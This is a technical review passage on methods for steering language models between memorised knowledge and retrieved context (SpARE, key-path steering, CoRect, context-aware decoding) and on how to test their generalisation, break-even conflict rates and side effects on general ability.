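A mean-difference vector may mix several properties because a model doesn't keep each one in its own dimension. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to pull them apart. Researchers train it to rewrite the residual stream $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then to reconstruct $h$ from that list:

$$z = f(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

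Here $f$ sets weak values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature and ideally responds to one recognisable thing. Autoencoders in this research often have about 131,000 features per layer. Each feature's row in $W_{\text{dec}}$ can serve as a steering vector.

SpARE, from *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), uses these features to control the choice between memory and context. It records them at the last prompt token and notes which source the model followed. It then ranks each feature by its mutual information with that choice:

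$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

where $Z$ is the feature's activity and $Y$ the source. Suppose a feature is active on 80 of 100 prompts where the model follows the context and on 20 of 100 where it follows memory. Its mutual information is 0.19, out of a possible 0.69, and a feature equally active on both would score 0. SpARE keeps the top-ranked features, adds those linked to the wanted source and removes those linked to the other.

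*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that SpARE beats earlier steering methods by 10% and contrastive decoding by 15%. SpARE steers at layers 13 to 16 in Llama 3 8B. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a better choice of layers. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder that, unlike SpARE's, compresses the activations into a short sequence of codes, and they measured how well the codes distinguished the two behaviours. They kept the layers where a random example of one behaviour scored above a random example of the other more than 88% of the time. This added layers 5, 11 and 12 to SpARE's four, though they still used SpARE's vectors.

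The comparison on Llama 3 8B gives exact-match percentages for answers from memory and from the context. Every prompt also included three examples without a conflict.

| Method | NQ-Swap, memory | NQ-Swap, context | MacNoise, memory | MacNoise, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
| DoLa | 25.5 | 44.3 | 16.5 | 68.5 |
| Activation addition | 37.9 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.0 |
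| Context-aware decoding | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| Different examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |
| REAL | 49.3 | 80.2 | 32.6 | 92.8 |

Feature-based steering clearly beats activation addition here, but REAL's better choice of layers adds at most 2.5 points to SpARE. On NQ-Swap, changing the examples in the prompt comes within about 4 points of SpARE and needs no access to the model's activations. SpARE's advantage also shrinks on other models. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Lou and colleagues found that it raised the share of contextual answers on NQ-Swap only from 49.4% to 52.7%, compared with a 35-point gain in this table. Their scoring also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

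### Fewer features, better chosen

SpARE can select more than 50 features in a single layer, and many of them may contribute little. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the features one at a time in two late layers of Gemma 2 9B. Some single features worked better than the whole group, and the best were not always near the top of the mutual information ranking. A feature can have high mutual information because another feature activates it, even if it has little effect of its own.

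Their September 2026 method starts from the same ranking and then tests how the features influence each other:

1. Strengthen each candidate feature alone. In its own layer and in each later layer under study, record the five features whose activity rises most.
2. Count how often each candidate appears in these records. A high count means that many other features work through it.
3. Among the candidates with high counts, find the one that changes the most answers by itself. Its layer is the key layer.
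4. Steer with the high-count features in the key layer and the layers before it, at the last prompt token.

In Gemma this left only eight features. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on prompts where the unmodified model had ignored the document, so the starting score is close to zero. The table compares the percentage of prompts on which SpARE and key-path steering switched the model to the document's answer.

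| Model | NQ-Swap, SpARE | NQ-Swap, key path | MacNoise, SpARE | MacNoise, key path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18% relative to SpARE's score, or 10 percentage points. More than half of that gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where SpARE's choice of layers was poor. Without that result, the average gain is less than 6 points. Context-aware decoding switched only 8% to 17% of these answers, so both feature methods are much stronger on the errors that are hardest to correct.

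Key-path steering has a clearer advantage on questions without a conflict. SpARE lowered accuracy on these from nearly 100% to between 77% and 95%, depending on the model and dataset, while key-path steering kept it at 95% or above. However, key-path steering needs trained autoencoders for many consecutive layers, and Zhang and colleagues found no suitable ones for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

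### Correcting hidden states without knowing the answer

Researchers compute all these vectors from examples with known answers, then apply the same vector to every prompt. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, February 2026) instead computes a new correction for each token as the model writes. It first estimates which token the document supports, then removes the parts of the feed-forward outputs that work against it.

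The motivation comes from 500 questions on which the model's memory conflicted with the document. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first in an early-exit reading at some layer but not in the final output. It lost first place before the last layer in 154 cases and at the last layer in 128. Ma and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks often overwrite an answer the model has already found in the document. However, ranking first at one layer out of many is a weak test, and some of these cases may be passing fluctuations.

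To guess the token, CoRect runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions. Using early-exit predictions from the last few layers of each run, it calculates the average increase in each token's log-probability due to the full prompt. It shortlists the tokens with the largest increases, adds a score to each based on the last layer's attention to that token in the document, and chooses the token with the highest total.

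The correction uses the token's output vector $u_t$. For every layer whose feed-forward output $m^{\ell}$ lowers the token's logit, meaning that $m^{\ell}\cdot u_t$ is negative, the new output is

$$\tilde{m}^{\ell} = m^{\ell} - \rho\,\frac{m^{\ell}\cdot u_t}{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}\,u_t$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength. If a block lowers the token's logit by 0.6, a strength of 1 cancels the reduction, and a strength of 1.5 turns it into an increase of 0.3. The model still chooses its own next token after the correction. This matters because the guess can be slightly wrong. In one example, outputting the guessed tokens directly produced "Ciff Richard", while CoRect wrote "Cliff Richard".

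The table shows exact-match scores for ordinary decoding, context-aware decoding and CoRect, in that order.

| Model | NQ-Swap | Ordinary NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.5 / 79.4 / 80.2 | 69.5 / 67.3 / 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.7 / 80.1 / 79.3 | 68.7 / 68.2 / 71.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 / 65.7 / 70.4 | 46.3 / 33.5 / 56.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.3 / 74.6 / 76.5 | 44.2 / 46.9 / 49.0 |

When the document conflicts with the model's memory, CoRect does about as well as context-aware decoding on two models and 2 to 5 points better on the other two. Its main benefit is on ordinary questions, where it improved all four models, while context-aware decoding harmed three of them. Some of that improvement could come from the wording of the answers. Qwen's score on TabMWP, a set of maths problems about tables, rose by almost 11 points, but on the same test Tao and Agrawal's exact-match gain vanished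 when a model judged the answers by meaning. CoRect also relies on the document being right. If a passage makes a plausible but wrong date more likely, CoRect may select that date as its target and increase its probability further.

### Why steering sometimes works backwards

A steering vector can have a positive effect on average and still do the opposite of what the user wants on many prompts. Braun and colleagues measured this for mean-difference vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about the model's personality and attitudes. They built each vector from 250 examples, tested it on 500 others and recorded how much it changed the logit difference between the wanted and unwanted answers.

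All seven ways of writing the training prompts gave a positive average shift. Yet on about a third of the test prompts the gap moved the wrong way, and for individual datasets this share ranged from 3% to 50%. If the shifts followed a bell curve, a third in the wrong direction would mean that their standard deviation was 2.3 times the average shift. (A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, because the lead may be large enough to absorb it.)

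Differently worded prompts often produced different vectors from the same examples, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the vectors worked about equally well. The choice of dataset mattered more than the wording. Steering worked best when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun and colleagues measured this as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average vector. In the two-dimensional example above, these similarities are 0.80, 0.59 and 0.98. Datasets with high similarities produced larger shifts and had fewer prompts that moved the wrong way.

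Separation between the two groups of activations predicted success as well. To measure it, project every activation onto the line through the two group averages and compare the distance between the averages with the spread around them:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

If the group averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. A constant vector moves every prompt by the same amount, so it suits the tight groups much better. The study covers one older model and no knowledge conflicts, so these measures are a sensible but still untested guide for conflict vectors.

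### Checks before using a vector

Agreement and separation are worth calculating first because they use the recorded activations and don't require generating text. It also helps to rebuild the vector from a separate sample of prompts. If the two versions point in clearly different directions, there are too few pairs. For knowledge conflicts, another vector built from irrelevant passages shows how much of the effect comes from including any passage at all.

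The remaining checks require prompts that were not used to build the vector. A user should record the shift in the logit gap on each prompt, not just the average, and let the model write full answers. The total should include outputs that contain both answers, neither answer or broken text. The test set also needs questions without a conflict, in roughly the proportion expected in the application.

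The coefficient should maximize the total number of right answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 200 test questions correctly without steering. A coefficient of 1 corrects 30 errors but makes 5 right answers wrong, for a total of 115. A coefficient of 2 corrects 45 errors but makes 30 right answers wrong, for a total of 105. Counting only corrected errors would favor the coefficient of 2, even though it produces ten fewer right answers.

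## Testing whether a fix carries over to other tasks and contexts

A setting can work well on the prompts used to choose it and fail on others. DoLa's gains on the first LLaMA models mostly disappeared on newer ones, and the heads that JuICE selected using prompts about capital cities hardly helped Phi-2 with coherent conflicts about company headquarters. To find out whether a fix will work in an application, a user has to change one feature of the test at a time and see whether the gain remains.

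### A test procedure

1. Choose every setting (layer, heads, strength) on one development set, then freeze it and test on fresh prompts of the same kind. If the gain shrinks, part of it came from picking the best of many settings.
2. Give each question several contexts: one that conflicts with the model's memory, one that agrees with it and one that is irrelevant. This separates a better choice between sources from a general habit of copying the text or ignoring it.
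3. Test new relations, such as authors if the development set contained capitals. A gain on capitals alone may mean that the fix only changes how the model handles geography.
4. Reword both the question and the conflicting statement. A gain that survives does not depend on one template.
5. Replace the artificial statements with natural documents. This rules out a fix that works only when the rival answer sits in a short, clean sentence.
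6. Repeat the whole procedure on another model, including the choice of settings. This shows whether the method works more generally, since the chosen heads or layers will rarely transfer.

At every step, the user should also run the unmodified model with and without a plain instruction, such as "answer only from the passage". If the instruction works as well as the fix, there is little reason to change the model's internals.

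Counting corrected and newly broken answers separately also helps show whether a net gain could be due to chance. Suppose a fix corrects 30 of 200 answers and breaks 20. The net gain is 10 answers, or 5 percentage points, but its standard error is about √(30 + 20), or 7 answers, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### Three kinds of context

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, carried out much of this procedure for seven techniques on 11 models. The models range from GPT-2 XL to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and include six versions of Qwen 2.5. CUB stands for Context Utilisation Benchmark, and the techniques are:

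- prompting, which uses the best of about 12 prompts for each model and dataset
- a multi-agent method, in which the model first judges whether the context is relevant and then checks whether its own answer follows it
- fine-tuning, which changes the weights and serves as a comparison
- PH3, which prunes attention heads, in one mode that favours the context and another that favours memory
- COIECD, a form of contrastive decoding that tries to detect conflicts and correct only those
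- ACD, which blends the predictions with and without the context according to how uncertain each one is.

The benchmark has three datasets. CounterFact consists of single sentences, 80% of them about capitals. Natural Questions (NQ) uses Wikipedia passages, and the conflicting passages contain a substituted answer. DRUID contains real claims and evidence from the web, and the model must answer "True", "False" or "None" (for insufficient evidence).

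Each question comes with a conflicting context, an irrelevant context or a gold context, which supports the right answer. With a gold or conflicting context, the model scores a point if it gives the context's answer. With an irrelevant context, it scores a point if it gives the same answer as it does with no context. The table shows the average change in percentage points from the unmodified model, calculated from the published scores. The number of models varies by technique because some techniques need access to the weights or logits, and others need a model that follows instructions.

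| Technique (models tested) | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | NQ, gold | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (11) | +51 | −5 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Fine-tuning (8) | +22 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +6 |
| Multi-agent (6) | +4 | +24 | −4 | −8 | +23 |
| PH3, towards context (6) | +35 | −34 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| PH3, towards memory (6) | −19 | 0 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
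| COIECD (8) | −4 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACD (8) | −36 | +10 | −3 | −5 | +17 |

On CounterFact, PH3 in its context mode gains 35 points when the context conflicts with the models' memory but loses 34 when the context is irrelevant, a loss that a test using only conflicting contexts would have missed. The pruned models seem to have become more likely to use whatever text they are given.

ACD has the opposite problem. It makes the model less affected by irrelevant text but also less likely to use a conflicting passage, and on NQ it lowers the score by 3 points with gold contexts. The multi-agent method gains more than ACD on irrelevant text in NQ but loses more on conflicting passages. Hagström and colleagues conclude that no technique handles both relevant and irrelevant contexts well.

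An average change near zero can also hide large changes in individual models. On irrelevant NQ passages, COIECD raised the score of the smallest Qwen base model from 22.4 to 45.8 but lowered the scores of five other models by 5 to 7 points. On the 7B base model, COIECD's scores all equal those of the unmodified model, which suggests that tuning had switched the correction off.

A model can raise these scores by following the context even when the context is false. The best prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on conflicting CounterFact statements from 2.6 to 100, while the model's share of true answers fell from 95.3% to 0%. Test results should therefore include accuracy against the true answer as well as agreement with the context.

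### From single sentences to natural documents

The large gains on CounterFact mostly disappear on NQ. PH3's context mode raised the score on conflicting statements for all six models on CounterFact but for only one of the six on NQ. Prompting gained 51 points on CounterFact and almost nothing on NQ.

The default prompts account for part of this difference. For CounterFact, the unmodified model received the statement and a sentence to complete, plus at most a short instruction if it was instruction-tuned. For NQ and DRUID, it received instructions and two worked examples. Every model scored above 92 on conflicting CounterFact statements with its best prompt, so a better starting prompt would have left the other techniques little to improve. Hagström and colleagues suggest that some techniques may only make up for poor prompting, which is the main reason to include a plain instruction in every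 comparison.

The heads that PH3 pruned also differed between datasets. To make the 7B Qwen base model favour the context, tuning selected seven heads on CounterFact, one on NQ and two on DRUID. The NQ head was not selected on either of the other datasets. It was also one of the three heads pruned on NQ to make the same model favour memory, so it is unlikely to control the choice between context and memory.

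A score can also mislead when most test items share the same answer, as DRUID's conflicting items do. About 84% of them count as conflicting only because the evidence doesn't settle the claim, so the expected answer is "None". PH3's memory mode raised the score of the instruction-tuned 7B Qwen model on these items from 57.1 to 81.4. On gold evidence, where the answer is "True" or "False", the same edit lowered the model's score from 87.8 to 3.1, probably because it made the model answer "None" to almost everything.

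In the context mode, PH3 raised the scores of two of the Qwen base models on DRUID's conflicting items by 27 to 29 points, but lowered their scores on gold evidence by 8 and 21 points. The other four models changed by less than 6 points on conflicting items. The DRUID results for irrelevant evidence are too uncertain to use because the test set has only about 17 such items, so a single answer changes the score by almost 6 points.

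NQ has weaknesses too. Some of its irrelevant passages may contain the answer, since they come from the same Wikipedia page as the answer, and in 244 cases (about 14%) most of the models switched to the right answer after reading them. In a manual check of 200 conflicting passages, 90% were adequate.

CUB's setup also favors the techniques, because Hagström and colleagues chose most settings separately for each dataset, using 198 development items that included all three kinds of context. A user who tunes on CounterFact and then deploys the fix on real documents should expect worse results. The benchmark covers single English passages of ordinary length, and it doesn't include steering vectors, JuICE or the original context-aware decoding.

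### New wordings and new relations

Fouilhé and colleagues, whose 31 models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, measured how far wording alone can move a model between memory and context. They kept the same false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and changed only what followed it:

- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
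- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital with the question-and-answer wording, but did so in 95% of cases with "Of course" and 71% with the plain sentence. Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95%. The largest difference between wordings was 95 points, although the abstract gives 80, which also appears in the separate test on Pythia. GPT-2 was much less sensitive, with differences of 7 to 16 points, so testing a fix on the older models common in this research may make it look more stable than it would be on a recent model.

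All 31 models received these prompts as plain text, without the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally expect, so the differences could be smaller in a chat application. The results also show only how much the baseline changes, not how well a particular correction still works.

Any fixed setting still has a problem when the starting point varies. The table shows this for context-aware decoding, which adds α times the document's effect to the contextual answer's lead over the parametric answer. The leads are invented logit gaps.

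| Wording | Lead without document | Lead with document | α needed for the contextual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −1 | above 0.33 |
| B | −5 | −3 | above 1.5 |
| C | −1 | 2 | none |

A user who tunes on wording A might choose a strength of 0.5, which corrects A but leaves B at −2, still wrong. On wording C, the model already follows the document, so the contrast has no benefit and risks damage on neutral passages. A user who tunes only on C would see no gain at any strength and might wrongly conclude that the method does nothing. Tuning a head scale or a steering coefficient has the same problem, since each has to overcome a gap whose size depends on the wording.

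Tuning on several wordings and testing on others is therefore safer. The score on the worst wording matters as much as the average, because users will phrase their questions in ways the developer did not choose. Comparing methods across papers is also unreliable if the papers used different templates, because the wording alone could account for a 30-point difference.

Unrelated text also had inconsistent effects. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of contextual answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 39 points in the 3B base version of Ministral-3. The share rose by 16 points in the base version of Qwen3-4B and fell by 28 in the post-trained version. By contrast, a coherent passage supporting the false answer increased the share in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

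Retrieved documents usually contain irrelevant sentences, so a fix tuned on a bare statement will face a different balance between contextual and memorized answers in practice. The position of the conflicting statement also matters. When it came after the plant-cell text, directly before the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the contextual answer in 41% of cases instead of 93%. A test set should therefore vary the amount of surrounding text and where the answer appears.

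The balance also shifted with the type of fact. Averaged over the 31 models, the memorised answer won 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company founders and headquarters. Some of the low figures reflect missing knowledge. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any book authors correctly even without a false statement in the prompt, so their prompts about authors contained no real conflict. New relations need the same check for prior knowledge as the original ones, or a fix may appear to resolve conflicts that never existed.

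On capitals, instruction tuning raised Ministral-3's share of memorised answers by 41 points, while post-training lowered Qwen3's by 10. An intervention strength chosen on a base model is therefore a poor guide to the strength its released chat version needs.

### Steering towards either source in long reasoning

When a model reasons at length before answering, its sources of information can conflict at any step, and one wrong choice can affect everything after it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, compared three kinds of intervention in this setting. They tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters that read images and text, using prompts in which image and memory, image and text, or text and memory conflicted.

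The first intervention, visual contrastive decoding, resembles context-aware decoding but contrasts the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted version. The second adds a steering vector at one layer. The third, probe-guided control, uses a small classifier trained to recognise conflicts from the model's hidden states. It multiplies the probability of each leading candidate token by $e^{\kappa P}$, where $P$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the token leads to no conflict and $\kappa$ sets the strength. With $\kappa$ at 2, the multiplier for a token with an estimate of 0.9 is 3.3 times the multiplier for one with an estimate of 0.3.

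Tang and colleagues tried to move the models towards each of the two conflicting sources in turn. The image was the reliable source in both kinds of conflict that involved it, and memory was the reliable source in conflicts with text. Moving the models towards the reliable source generally worked. Probe-guided control reduced obvious errors by about 30%, and visual contrastive decoding raised the rate of supported claims by 15% in conflicts between image and memory. Moving the models towards the other source mostly had little effect or made the output worse.

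This asymmetry is hard to interpret because the same source was always reliable within each type of conflict. The models might be harder to steer towards a particular source, or towards false information from any source. Tang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning biases models towards what the user provides, but that fits poorly with the conflicts between text and memory, where steering towards memory was easier. In the text-only tests by Lou and colleagues, steering helped in both directions but not equally, so a user who needs both directions has to test both.

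The methods also ranked differently on different models. The table shows the rate of conflict during reasoning on prompts where the image and text disagreed. Lower rates are better.

| Model | Unmodified | Visual contrastive decoding | Steering vector | Probe-guided control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Ocean-R1-7B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
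| Llama-3.2V-11B-cot | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Visual contrastive decoding halved the conflict rate in one model and increased it fivefold in another. Probe-guided control was the most consistent, though it did not improve the Llama model, which already had few conflicts. A lower conflict rate does not necessarily mean a higher share of right answers, so tests of long reasoning should also score the final answer.

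### How many conflicts a fix needs

Even a fix that passes all these tests may not be worth using if conflicts are rare. Suppose a fix gains $b$ points on questions with a conflict and loses $d$ points on the rest. If conflicts make up a share $q$ of all questions, the average score changes by $qb - (1-q)d$. The fix therefore pays only if

$$q > \frac{d}{b+d}$$

If a fix gains 30 points on inputs with conflicts and loses 5 points on the rest, it raises the average score only when conflicts make up more than 5/35, or about 14%, of inputs. At 10% conflicts, the average falls by 1.5 points. At 20%, it rises by 2 points.

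Few studies have measured how often a model's memory conflicts with retrieved passages in practice. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 1,000 questions from four datasets, with ten passages retrieved for each question through Google Search. The model's memory conflicted with the passages on 19.2% of the questions. About 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer.

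A fix that favours the document can help only in conflicts where the document is right. The passages were right in 52.6% of all the conflicts, and the model's memory was right in the other 47.4%. The fix can therefore help on only about 10% of all questions, which is below the example's threshold of 14%, even though the full 19.2% is above it. If the fix lowers the score by 5 points on all other questions, the average score falls by about 1.5 points. The loss would be larger if the fix lowered scores more where the document was wrong, which is likely because it strengthens the wrong answer there.

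The same reasoning applies to context-aware decoding. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, it broke even when about 21% of cases involved conflicts. It would probably do more harm than good on questions like those in *Astute RAG*, although the two studies used different models and documents.

The 19.2% figure comes from one model that is now more than two years old. A newer model may know more and may be out of date on different questions. The rate also depends on search quality. For most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, conflicts were most common when one passage in ten contained the right answer, and much rarer when none did. This suggests that passages without the answer were more often irrelevant than false.

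*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites a higher figure from earlier work, that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. This figure measures disagreement between documents, so it can't be used as $q$ when the fix chooses between a document and the model's memory.

Pham Van and Tran generalise the break-even calculation. They prove that if only the mix of questions changes, the average score of any method with fixed behaviour varies linearly with the share of correct contexts. A method that does well on correct contexts and badly on wrong ones can therefore look excellent or poor depending on how many of each the test set contains.

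The GRACE benchmark shows how much a method's benefit can depend on the context. It pairs each question with database facts that are right, incomplete, wrong, or a mix of right and wrong, so only the context varies. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods when the context was right, at 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the unmodified model. Across all four kinds of context, however, it scored 15.0, compared with 27.5 for the unmodified model.

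Most of the damage came from questions that the model could have declined to answer. When the context was wrong and the model knew the answer from memory, it answered wrongly in 20% of cases without AdaCAD and 70% with it. It answered correctly in only 11% to 13% of cases either way. The contrast had turned refusals into wrong answers, which would not change ordinary accuracy because both count as failures.

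Pham Van and Tran also built a system that takes the expected share of right contexts as a setting. Given the true share, it scored 35.0 on the same model, 7.5 points above the best alternative. Few users know that share, but they can estimate it by running the model on a sample of real questions with and without the retrieved documents, then checking by hand which source is right whenever the answers differ. With 200 questions, an observed share of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so judging a fix that needs a share of 14% would take a larger sample.

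## Measuring what a fix costs in general ability and computing

A fix can correct the answers it targets and still leave the model worse at arithmetic, less fluent or slower. The break-even sum in the previous section covers only the questions an application already receives, so a user needs further tests to measure other effects. There are four side effects to test for, since a fix can avoid three and still have the fourth.

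| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Right answers turned wrong | Run the model with and without the fix on the same questions and count the changes in each direction |
| Lower scores on unrelated tests | Compare scores on MMLU and GSM8K at the exact setting planned for use |
| Worse fluency or instruction following | Let the model write freely, then score the text for fluency, relevance, repetition and obedience to instructions |
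| Extra computing | Record time per token, tokens per answer and peak memory on the same hardware |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities. The model only has to choose one of four letters for each question, so guessing scores 25%. GSM8K, the set of primary-school maths problems from the layer-contrast tests, requires several written steps, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. A fix that leaves MMLU scores unchanged can still lower GSM8K scores.

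For fluency, researchers often ask another model to grade the text. A cheaper check is to calculate how likely the unmodified model finds the edited model's output. For an output of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the cross-entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and a higher value means less natural text. Repetitive text can score well on this measure because each repetition is easy to predict, so it helps to count repeated phrases too. For instruction following, the IFEval test uses requests that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

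### Averages that hide changed answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a fix leaves the score at 70%. The answers could have changed as follows.

| | Right with the fix | Wrong with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 620 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 220 |

The average is the same as if the fix had changed nothing, but 160 answers have switched between right and wrong, and the model now fails 11% of the questions it used to answer correctly. These changes matter to anyone who has already checked the model on particular questions or built other software around its answers.

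Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that samples its answers will also vary between runs without the fix. Running the unmodified model twice estimates how many right answers are lost by chance, which can then be compared with the number lost after the fix. It also helps to check each subject separately, because a gain in law can hide a loss in chemistry when scores are averaged.

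### Eleven side effects on one suite

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its October 2026 suite, SteerScope, includes two prompting methods and two that change the weights. The task was to make the model's answers express a given concept from a set of 500. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

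The suite measures eleven side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the original instruction, also scored from 0 to 2
- scores on MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (easier problems from a harder maths test), IFEval and TruthfulQA
- two measures of social bias
- the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the share of harmless ones that it refuses.

To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

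$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{before}} - x_j^{\text{after}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on measure $j$ and $s_j$ is that measure's range. The sign is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. A $D$ of 0.10 means the eleven measures worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

Activation methods could have a stronger effect than the main prompting method, but only with a larger combined loss. In the prompting method, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept and places it before the user's request. A-PSR, an activation method that learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength for each token, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with a combined loss of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger model, with a combined loss of 0.12.

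The next table shows results for four of the methods on the 2B model, using 50 concepts. The losses are in points on the two-point scales. "Other languages" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Fluency loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
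| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained on preferences (RePS) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The last row is the most relevant to knowledge conflicts, because most conflict vectors are mean differences. The vector in that row had a third of the prompt's effect and reduced fluency far more. Its fluency loss more than doubled in languages other than the one used to build it, so testing only in that language can understate the loss.

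The comparison may be unfair to some methods, because all single-layer methods edited layer 20 in both models, although the smaller model has 26 layers and the larger has 42. Inserting a concept also pulls an answer away from the question almost by design, which a vector for following a document need not do. The results are a reason to test a plain prompt first, but they don't show how large the losses from a conflict vector would be.

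The combined score can also hide changes that cancel out. If steering raises a model's refusal rate by 20 percentage points on both harmful and harmless requests, the measure for harmful requests improves by 20 points and the measure for harmless requests worsens by 20. The changes sum to zero, even though the model has become less useful for ordinary requests.

Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method by taking the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores for each answer. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. Scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. The harmonic mean suits choosing a steering strength because a strong effect can't make up for an irrelevant answer. However, they chose the strengths on the same English prompts they used for scoring, so the published scores at those strengths may be slightly too high.

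### Forecasting which behaviours will change

Benchmarks can miss changes in style or caution. In August 2026, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with mean-difference vectors, in four steps:

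1. Keep only the vectors that reliably change their own behaviour, which left 47 to 52 per model.
2. Apply each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, with four answers at each strength.
3. Have another model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
4. For each pair of behaviours, fit a line to the scores as the strength increases. Its average slope is the side effect.

Steering one behaviour caused a statistically significant change in 22 to 33 others on average, or 33% to 50% of those tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007.

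One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made answers either shorter or longer and more explanatory. In question answering, a longer answer can lower the exact match score even if the fact in it stays the same.

Comparing two vectors' directions is a common but weak way to predict side effects, and the best version of this check explained at most 23% of their variation. This is partly because side effects are often one-sided. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. Low similarity to a model's refusal vector isn't evidence of safety either, because similarity to that vector showed no useful relationship with the measured change in refusals.

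Ong and colleagues instead forecast side effects from the unsteered model. They learn a matrix $W$ that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer, and a probe $r_j$ that recognises behaviour $j$ in the later activations. The forecast for steering with vector $v_i$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

A positive value predicts more of behaviour $j$ and a negative value predicts less. For example, if $W$ turns a vector into (0.5, −0.2) and the probe is (1, 3), the forecast is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, a slight decrease.

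The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects in the tenth it expected to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right for 50% to 58% of them. The predictions required about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary outputs per model, while measuring the side effects in full required about 128,000 steered outputs.

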